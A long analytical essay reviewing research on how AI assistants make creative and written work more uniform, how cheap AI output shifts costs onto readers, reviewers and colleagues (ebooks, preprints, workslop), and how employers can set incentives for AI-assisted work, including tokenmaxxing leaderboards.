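These differences are small and the models are obsolete, but comparing the two models suggests that sharing a model makes people's work more alike mainly to the extent that the model repeats itself. Each group shared a single model and took about the same amount of text from it, yet only the InstructGPT essays became significantly more alike. The parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before. The GPT-3 group scored between the other two groups in every row, so a larger experiment might have found a small effect for GPT-3 too.

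### The part that AI writes is the part that converges

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether it matters what the AI contributes. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to complete sentences such as "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about a boring class or a messy room. Some worked without AI. Others first received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. The rest wrote their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations for it.

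The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the rest of its group, leaving out the explanations. Higher numbers mean less variety.

| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. In the other AI group they stayed about as varied, which is not surprising because AI was not used for the metaphors there. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, the work within each AI group was more alike than the work in the group without AI, and the two AI groups did not clearly differ. These results fit the essay experiment, where the text people wrote themselves stayed varied. An employer who lets AI polish reports can therefore expect the wording to become more alike while the findings stay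 different, provided that people work out the findings first.

Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but the difference shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 when AI supplied the ideas. Those who worked with the AI in their own language had the most varied results. They chose the language themselves, though, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

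The study also tested whether AI could replace the group. For every writer, Dong and Yakura gave three models a description of that person's age, education, first language and other characteristics, and asked for the same metaphors. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The most varied one, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average similarity of about 0.56. Having the model write in each person's own language and then translate lowered this to 0.53. Other models reached about 0.50 with a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Only GPT-4o mini went lower, and at that point one word in seven was gibberish.

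Instructions to the AI also affect which features converge. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays in three ways, and GPT-5 graded the results. The table gives the average quality on a scale of 1 to 6 and the change from the original essays in *variance*, a measure of how widely grades spread.

| | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite in your own way |
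|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (originally 2.69) | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| Variance in cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Variance in originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Variance in depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Variance in number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

Cohesion, meaning how well the paragraphs connect, became almost uniform. With the simplest instruction, the weakest third of essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 and the strongest third from 3.5 to 4.1. Few teachers would regret that, but the fall in structural originality is more worrying. The average score of the 34 most original essays dropped from 2.9 to 2.1, although part of this is probably chance, because essays selected for very high scores tend to score lower the next time.

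Inoshita and colleagues conclude from the 89% increase that a specific prompt can turn homogenization into diversification. The increase is less impressive than it looks because the average depth also rose, from 2.1 to 3.4 out of 5, and the spread shrank slightly relative to that average. No students took part in the rewriting, and students who write their own prompts and reject some of the changes would probably keep more variety than a single fixed prompt does.

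### Why people keep using AI when the group loses

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Suppose 100 writers face the ten plots and 50 already use the assistant. If one more writer switches, that writer's expected rating rises by a point. The chance that two stories match rises by only about 0.9 percentage points, and nearly all of the harm from that increase falls on editors and readers. The same reasoning applies to each remaining writer, and when all 100 have switched, every story has the same plot.

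The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes how this could reinforce itself. Writers who learn that their AI-inspired stories get better ratings have a reason to use AI more, which may reduce variety further. Readers who tire of the favorite plot would eventually rate it lower, but that will happen late if each of them sees only a few stories.

Dong and Yakura measured these incentives by having 351 people rate the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Native speakers who got metaphors from the AI gained 4.8 points for novelty and surprise, and 3.1 points for how well the metaphor fit and how well the writer explained it. Those who got only explanations from the AI gained 2.9 and 3.2 points, so they lost little by thinking of their own metaphors.

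Non-native speakers, by contrast, gained 3.7 points for fit and explanation when AI supplied the metaphor, but had no clear gain of either kind when they supplied it themselves. They therefore had the least personal incentive to keep contributing their own ideas, even though they added the most variety to the group.

The AI's metaphors also helped weak work more than strong work. Among native speakers, novelty ratings rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the distribution and by 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, only about the lowest-rated fifth of the work became more novel. A company that needs one exceptional idea would therefore gain less than the average gains suggest, and would have a narrower set of ideas to choose from.

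### One shared model, or many models that answer alike

People's work could converge because they all use one assistant, or because different assistants give similar answers. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to restore variety by buying from several suppliers. In the ten-plot example, suppose half the writers use AI, split evenly between two assistants. If the assistants have different favorite plots, the chance of a match is 20% instead of 32.5%. If both have the same favorite, the chance stays at 32.5%.

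The best-known evidence that models answer alike is *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and in the main analysis put 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching." In the paper's main example, the models' metaphors about time formed two visible clusters, one around "time is a river" and one around "time is a weaver."

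Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, whose cosine is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that had different ideas but the same request, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a typical cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

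Some convergence remains even by the stricter standard. The original paper's pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did. The critique also found the answers more concentrated than two clusters would suggest. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested with newer models, so it makes the problem look worse than it typically is.

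Neither paper shows that people would have given more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. Answers from the 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole group, so small models did not cause the pattern.

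For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first examples that American students thought of.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| Share who named oak as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Effective number of answers, counting each model once (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that different models answer alike, because repeated answers from a single model cannot affect it. Three answers drawn at random from the models' pool would all be "oak" 86% of the time, compared with 3% for three people. When models avoid the most common answer, they also tend to pick the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup.

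The comparison with people is only approximate. The students all came from one country and were listing as many examples as they could, around 2004. When naming a country, two thirds of them chose their own, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada. One-word answers are also weak evidence of whether two long reports would reach the same conclusion. But the census still shows strong convergence, and the doubts about embeddings and missing human baselines don't apply to it.

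It is unclear whether new models will be more or less alike. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next, while some of the latest Claude models became less so. Switching off the reasoning that models do before replying made answers more unusual in 22 of the 25 models that allowed it.

### Where models lose their variety

Developers turn a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant in up to three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from example answers. In *preference optimization*, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates answers and receives a reward for good ones.

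Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3, a family of models whose intermediate versions are public, were after each post-training stage. They asked for 16 answers to each request in 15 kinds of task and compared the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

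| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of just two other models, while the Instruct version had more varied examples. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when variety disappears. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct version's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.

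Some of the lost variety had no value, because it came from the many ways an answer can be wrong. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the loss remained in a test of following instructions, but only 38% in a programming test. For stories, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the trade-off between better pieces and a narrower collection also appears within a single model. As the Think version's stories became more alike in meaning, their wording became more varied, so measuring wording alone would have shown an increase in variety.

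Parikh likewise found that fine-tuning made the largest difference. In one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the share of answers matching the 105 models' most common one rose from 23% to 54% during fine-tuning and reached only 57% after the later stages. But base models already tended to favor the same answers. Given each category's top answers from the census, they ranked the most common one first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. This suggests that competing companies' assistants agree because the models learned similar preferences from similar text, and fine-tuning then made them choose the leading answer much more consistently.

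Researchers disagree about how much users can do about this. Karouzos and colleagues say that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem by themselves, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which did not bring variety back. Schaeffer and colleagues tested different prompts, and all five that asked for originality spread the answers' embeddings more widely. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could be chance. In Parikh's census, asking 44 models for an unusual fruit tripled the number of different fruits, but 44% of the answers were durian. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that prompts based on creativity techniques made five models' design ideas more original, but the models' ideas still resembled one another's.

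### When sameness costs something

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variety is desirable depends on the task. Answers to factual questions and warnings about dangerous drugs should agree, while brainstormed ideas and portrayals of people should vary. A single request can call for both agreement and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts about drug interactions as everyone else, but also a wide choice of treatments.

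Sameness of form is often harmless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* documents that after ChatGPT's release, programmers in competitions converged on 42 as their *random seed*, the number that starts a random number generator. Almost any other number would have worked as well. If twenty analysts adopt the same report layout, their clients can find the figures faster. Much of the convergence in writing may also be in form, though a uniform style is a greater loss in a novel than in a safety manual. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but kept the core content.

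In invention and research, the harm from everyone using the same approach can far outweigh the benefit of that approach being better. Suppose five laboratories try five different approaches to a problem, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five instead follow an AI assistant's advice to use a single approach with a 30% chance of working, each laboratory is more likely to succeed. But if that approach works either for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 30%.

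Advice has a similar problem. A manager who asks three assistants whether to merge two departments may take their agreement as confirmation, but models with similar training could easily share a mistake. Training can also remove much of a model's variety on contested questions. On a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety.

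## Counting the costs that fall on readers, reviewers and colleagues

Suppose an analyst saves an hour by sending colleagues a six-page memo drafted by an AI assistant instead of writing two pages by hand. The longer memo takes each colleague five more minutes to read. With twelve readers, the extra reading adds up to an hour and cancels the saving. With thirty, the firm loses a net hour and a half, although the analyst still records an hour saved.

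Mistakes add to the lost time. If one such memo in five contains an error that wastes two hours of somebody's time, the expected loss is another 24 minutes per memo, and the firm loses time once there are eight readers. In general, a shortcut that saves the sender *s* minutes wastes the group's time overall when *n* × *r* + *q* × *c* is greater than *s*. Here *n* is the number of readers, *r* the extra minutes each one spends, *q* the chance of a mistake, and *c* the minutes a mistake wastes.

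Economists call a cost like this an *externality*, because it falls on people other than the one who decides. The analyst could spend 20 minutes cutting the memo to two pages and checking its figures, which would save its thirty readers at the firm nearly three hours in total. But the analyst has little reason to do it, because the time saved is other people's.

The formula leaves out any benefit to readers, who may learn something from a memo that nobody would have had time to write by hand. It also assumes they have to read what they are sent. Someone shopping for a novel can ignore most of what is on sale, but a scientist reviewing papers or a programmer maintaining an open-source project has to read enough of each submission to judge it.

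### Ebooks on Amazon

The best evidence about readers who can choose what they read comes from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a study of Amazon ebooks. New releases stayed near 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 by late 2025. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many new releases as the busiest month in 2022.

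To see how many of the books contained AI writing, the researchers ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen titles through a commercial detector. It flagged almost none of the books published before 2023, which suggests it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The flagged share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The growth in releases would imply roughly these shares if people had kept writing as many books without AI as before.

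Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they counted how many people had rated each one and adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This measures popularity, not literary merit. Compared with other books from the same category and month, AI books received 61% fewer ratings, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. In the first version of their paper, they mention one author whose 456 titles in the sample had 37 ratings in total.

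Most of the gap in popularity comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. In eight categories where the researchers could follow individual authors, AI books from 2023 had 89% fewer ratings than books without AI. When they compared books by the same author, the AI books had only 35% fewer. Both gaps had narrowed by 2025.

### Why readers can gain when the average falls

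Readers choose which books to buy, so they can benefit from a larger selection even if most of the additions are poor. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with a hypothetical market that grows from 200,000 books to a million while average quality falls by half a standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, the number of good books changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New books | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
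| Books at least 2 standard deviations above the old average | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| Books at least 3 standard deviations above the old average | 270 | 233 |

Readers get over a third more good books, but slightly fewer outstanding ones. Similarly, in the real market, the 200 most popular new titles in each category and month have not become more popular as the number of releases grew, but the titles ranked below them have.

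The researchers then estimated *consumer surplus*, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did. The first version, from January 2026, put the long-run gain at a quarter to a half, but had no measure of which books contained AI. The May revision compared all the books on sale with only those that showed no sign of AI, and found that the AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

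The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, says in its summary that AI books raised surplus "only modestly." This doesn't necessarily mean the estimate fell again, because the May version also called the effects modest. The new title replaces "Quality" with "Usage," which better describes what the ratings measure.

According to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, surplus would have fallen by 13% if the average quality of books had dropped while their number stayed the same. The increase in releases, from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, produced a gain of about 5% instead.

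All these estimates depend on how willing readers are to substitute one book for another. The 7.2% becomes 9.8% if books are less interchangeable than the researchers assumed, and 3.2% if they are more interchangeable. The model also can't account for any harm from having too many books, because surplus rises with the total appeal of everything on sale, and even a worthless book never lowers it. The 7.2% therefore leaves out the extra half hour a traveler might need to find a reliable guidebook. Star ratings shorten that search for later buyers, but only after earlier buyers have paid for the bad guidebooks.

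### What happens to other authors and artists

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT have since released more books, so AI has not driven them out, though they may be earning less from each book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched daily sales records to the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026.

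| Share of the text that a detector attributed to AI | Share of books | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 11.3% |

A book in the last group earned about half as much as one without AI text. But these books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one brought in $643,000.

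The paper reports that the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Both figures exaggerate the market's growth, because the sample has no books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. A better comparison uses each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text.

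AI books taking sales from the others could explain this, but so could an increase in human-written books or a change in readers' spending. The exception supports the first explanation. In fantasy and horror, where AI books arrived last and were least common, revenue per book rose by 35% among books without AI text.

When one author loses a sale to another, the second gains what the first loses, whereas a colleague's wasted hour benefits no one. The reader may be just as happy, but readers also lose if authors they like stop writing.

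Some artists seem to have left the market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies and news sites license. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The platform still banned them for subjects that involve brand names, so the researchers could compare subjects where AI images were allowed with those where they were not.

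Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of new images per month rose by 78% and sales rose by 39%. The variety of images increased by between 28% and 35%, depending on the measure, but the number of active artists who did not use AI fell by about 23%. Sales grew more slowly than the supply of images, so each image became less likely to sell.

The increase in variety is compatible with the experiments in which AI made stories and essays more alike. Those experiments compared equal numbers of works, while the platform gained thousands of images and many new artists. A larger collection can be more varied overall even if its works resemble one another more. Buyers can judge a picture at a glance, so looking through a large selection takes them less time than it would with books or scientific papers.

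### What reviewers lose when polish is cheap

Scientists are also producing more with AI, but each paper takes an expert hours to evaluate. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online without waiting for peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

The researchers built a detector by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and comparing the words in the two versions. They counted a scientist as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewrites. Compared with similar scientists who showed no sign of using AI, these users then posted 36% more papers in an archive for fields such as physics and computer science, 53% more in a biology archive, and 60% more in an archive for the social sciences and humanities.

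The increase was smallest, 23.7%, for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted in the physics and computer science archive. It was largest, 89.3%, for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions. AI probably helps scientists most when they have to write in a second language. That is a good reason to value some of the extra papers, which may contain sound research that would otherwise have reached readers late or not at all.

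These percentages may be too high. The method can identify scientists as users only when they post a paper, so it is more likely to pick people in a productive period. The researchers acknowledge this. On the other hand, the data end in mid-2024, and later models can do much more of the work.

Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

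This compares AI-assisted papers only with one another, so it does not establish that they are worse on average than unassisted papers. One plausible explanation is that authors who leave in an assistant's ornate wording are also less careful with their research. Another is that reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI and mark the paper down regardless of the science.

Editors used to be able to treat good writing as a clue to a paper's quality before anyone had studied it. Suppose an editor receives 100 papers, 20 of them good, and that 16 of the good papers and 16 of the others are polished. If the editor sends out only the polished papers, reviewers read 32 papers and find 16 good ones. If AI makes every paper polished, the editor has to send out 80 papers, 2.5 times as many, to expect to find the same 16. If submissions also increase by half without adding any good papers, the number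 rises to 120.

The old signal was also unfair. It caused the editor to miss four good papers, perhaps because their authors wrote poor English. Those authors now have a better chance, but Kusumegi and colleagues warn that busy editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would take away much of what outsiders have gained from AI.

Polish has become a less reliable sign of good work in offices too. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of how AI obscures people's performance at work, describes workers who edit AI-written text to pass it off as their own, even inserting errors. This editing takes effort but doesn't make the text more useful to its readers.

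### Workslop

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the term *workslop* for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair or complete it. In their online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece (Fortune, 2025). Using the workers' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

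News reports often give the $186 a month as a cost per employee, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* specifies that it is per *affected* employee. In a company of 10,000 where 40% are affected, that comes to $8.9 million a year. If everyone bore the cost, it would be $22 million.

Most of the $9 million can't be blamed on AI, either. BetterUp says that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. By that estimate, AI added less than a fifth of the time, and the annual figure falls to about $1.6 million. The calculation also leaves out the time that senders save. If a sender saves an hour and the recipient loses an extra 20 minutes, they save 40 minutes overall.

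The full two hours would count, however, if the document would not have existed without AI. Someone who used to send one report a month and now sends four has given colleagues three more to deal with. To know which figure to use, a company has to find out whether its employees are using AI to write documents they would have written anyway or to write additional ones. The survey's published figures don't distinguish the two.

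There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits when they believe their staff use AI badly. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and they estimated their own lost time. The survey also has no comparable figure from before AI, and as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out, employees were already producing poor memos and slides.

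*Workslop*, a later preprint by the same researchers, reports similar results from 962 workers but isn't independent confirmation. Of those workers, 38% had received workslop, which took up about 3.4 hours a month, and 52.7% admitted to sending some. Sending it was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say in how they used it, or worked for organizations that encouraged its use.

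Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Someone who did so even once would count toward the 66%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens. They also describe how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologized for a A$440,000 report, written for a government client, that contained several AI-generated errors.

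Estimates of how common workslop is depend heavily on the question asked. In an April 2026 survey of 2,078 American workers by Founder Reports, which Q923 Radio summarized, 45% said they had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. But only 7% said this happened regularly, and 16% had done it once or twice. Together, the surveys make it likely that many office workers have received careless AI work, but they are much weaker evidence of what it costs.

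Recipients may need longer to repair a document than its sender would have needed to check it. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who says that people usually know when something they are creating is good enough but have no such stopping point when looking for errors that may not exist. Checking is even harder for the recipient than for the sender, because the recipient doesn't know what was in the prompt or which figures somebody has already checked.

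Workslop also hurts the sender's reputation. According to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*, people who received workslop thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before. That gives senders a reason to check their next document, but only if someone tells them what was wrong with the last one.

### Caps, labels and screening

The organizations between producers and readers have tried to limit the volume of submissions, screen them, or require producers to disclose their use of AI.

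In September 2023, Amazon capped uploads at three books a day per author. Monthly releases have roughly doubled since then. The cap may have prevented a larger increase, but it is far too high to affect most people who write with AI. It allows 1,095 books a year. In the eight categories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed, the tenth most prolific author published about 20 books a year before ChatGPT and just over 100 in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a novelist who reportedly released more than 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names, still less than one a day on average.

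A much lower cap would reduce the volume, but it would treat a careful publisher with many authors the same as someone who uploads unread drafts. A cap is easier to justify where every submission takes up a reviewer's time than in a bookstore, where customers can ignore most of the stock.

Disclosure has done little for book buyers so far. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it does not tell customers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' detector found AI text in 37% of their 14,419 books, but they found no disclosure in any of them. Authors have little reason to volunteer the information, because disclosure can count against them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft employees, cites research in which people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust and seemed less competent.

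The stock-image platform requires artists to label AI images, shows the labels to buyers, and uses software to detect unlabeled AI images. People also review every submission for technical quality and originality. Sales, variety and estimated quality all rose after the platform admitted AI images. This is the most encouraging example of gatekeeping, but Goldberg and Lam had no comparable platform without labels or reviews, so they can't tell how much these rules contributed. Even with the rules, the platform lost artists who work without AI.

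On the platform, fewer of the artists working without AI left the markets for pictures of people than left other markets. Pictures of recognizable people require a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to supply for an AI-generated face. Goldberg and Lam think this requirement may help AI and non-AI images coexist, though early image generators may just have been worse at drawing people.

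It is practical for people to examine every submission when each one is a picture. For scientific papers, Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could look for inconsistent methods and verify claims, but they are unsure whether this would help human reviewers or create new problems. An AI reviewer that misses errors would also give weak papers another false sign of quality. Editors could test an AI reviewer by planting errors in a sample of papers and counting how many it finds.

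Offices usually have no one who screens work before it is passed on, so each recipient has to do it alone. In a survey by the résumé company Zety, 57% of workers who had encountered workslop wanted clearer quality standards and 44% wanted more time for review and editing. The survey didn't test whether either measure works.

An analyst who sends thirty readers a memo made with AI could add a short note stating which figures somebody has compared with their sources and which conclusions are the assistant's own. The note would take a few minutes to write and could save each reader from repeating the same checks. A "made with AI" label alone would not help readers much, because they still wouldn't know which parts to check. A firm could try these notes in half of its teams and ask recipients to record how long they spend on each document.

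## Setting targets for people who work with AI

An analyst who sends thirty colleagues an unchecked memo may be doing what the firm rewards. The employer can change the reward, but the things it can easily count, such as reports, lines of code or use of the AI itself, are poor evidence of whether anyone checked the work. Economists studied this problem long before AI assistants existed.

### When the firm can measure only one task

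Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Applied to the analyst, the simplest version of their model has five steps:

1. The analyst spends *t*₁ hours drafting and *t*₂ hours checking. The firm can count the drafts but can't observe the checking.
2. The firm pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of drafts.
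3. The personal cost of the work depends only on the total hours, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Up to some total, the analyst is content to work without a bonus.
4. If α is above zero, moving an hour from checking to drafting earns the analyst α at no personal cost, so the analyst does no checking at all.
5. If α is zero, the analyst has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours however the firm asks.

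If unchecked reports are worthless to the firm, any bonus for drafts leaves it with nothing of value. A fixed wage is then best, even if the firm can count the drafts perfectly.

The result is so stark because the model treats drafting and checking as interchangeable and unchecked reports as worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general version. When the firm measures drafting exactly and can't measure checking at all, the best bonus is

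α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what another hour of drafting and another hour of checking are worth to the firm. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome checking becomes with each extra hour of drafting, and C₂₂ is the same measure for each extra hour of checking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours of checking the analyst gives up for each extra hour of drafting. If drafting is worth $50 an hour, checking is worth $60, and each extra hour of drafting displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is 50 − 60 × 0.5, or $20. If the two tasks didn't compete, the best bonus would be $50.

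*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) explains two ways a firm can encourage checking. The firm can reward checking directly, even if it can only measure it poorly, or it can reduce the reward for drafting, so that people lose less by taking time to check.

Pay in some industries fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to raise this month's sales bears the loss in its future value, but a manager would not. Commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time, while home remodeling contracts rarely do, perhaps because commercial buyers are better at specifying and monitoring quality. By the same reasoning, an advertiser that tests every ad can safely pay for volume if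 the pay also depends on the test results.

### Piece rates with and without AI

Suppose the analyst works a 40-hour week and earns $100 per report. As before, checking takes two hours, and AI cuts drafting from four hours to one.

| | Reports if checked | Reports if unchecked | Pay if checked | Pay if unchecked | Gain from skipping checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.7 | 10 | $667 | $1,000 | 50% |
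| With AI | 13.3 | 40 | $1,333 | $4,000 | 200% |

The percentage gain in output from skipping checks is the checking time divided by the drafting time, so it grows as drafting gets faster. If a draft took 15 minutes and checking it took two hours, skipping the checks would raise output by 800%.

Most people also care about doing good work. Suppose the analyst would give up $40 to avoid sending out an unchecked report. Without AI, a week of ten unchecked reports is worth $1,000 minus $400, or $600, to the analyst. A checked week is worth $667, so the analyst checks. With AI, a week of forty unchecked reports is worth $4,000 minus $1,600, or $2,400, while a checked week is worth $1,333. The analyst stops checking, even though the pay rule is the same and the analyst cares just as much about doing good work.

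If the firm halves the piece rate to $50 when it introduces AI, a checked week still pays $667, but an unchecked week is worth only $400 to the analyst, so the analyst keeps checking. The analyst would reasonably object to doubling output for the same pay. The firm can share the gain by adding, say, $300 a week to the analyst's salary. This doesn't affect the decision to check, because the analyst receives it either way.

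### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, several technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens their AI tools used. People called the race to use more tokens *tokenmaxxing*. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026).

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per worker, or around 500 million words, more than anyone could read in a month. Agents use tokens every time they reread a file, so a token count is a poor measure of how much work people produce and a worse measure of its value.

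Some executives defended heavy use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that something is wrong if an engineer who costs $500,000 isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. But Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, and one outstanding engineer's results are weak evidence of what everyone else would achieve with the same budget. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, gave a better argument for some kind of incentive. He told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without one, though he thought Amazon's approach was unhealthy.

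The *Financial Times* reported on May 12, 2026 that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Employees gamed the leaderboards by running trivial tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents. The Decoder summarizes the story in *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

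Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after their managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Holmström's lecture offers a reason why an indicator can change behavior with little or no money attached. Employees want to impress the people who decide on promotions, and treat the indicator as a sign of what those people want.

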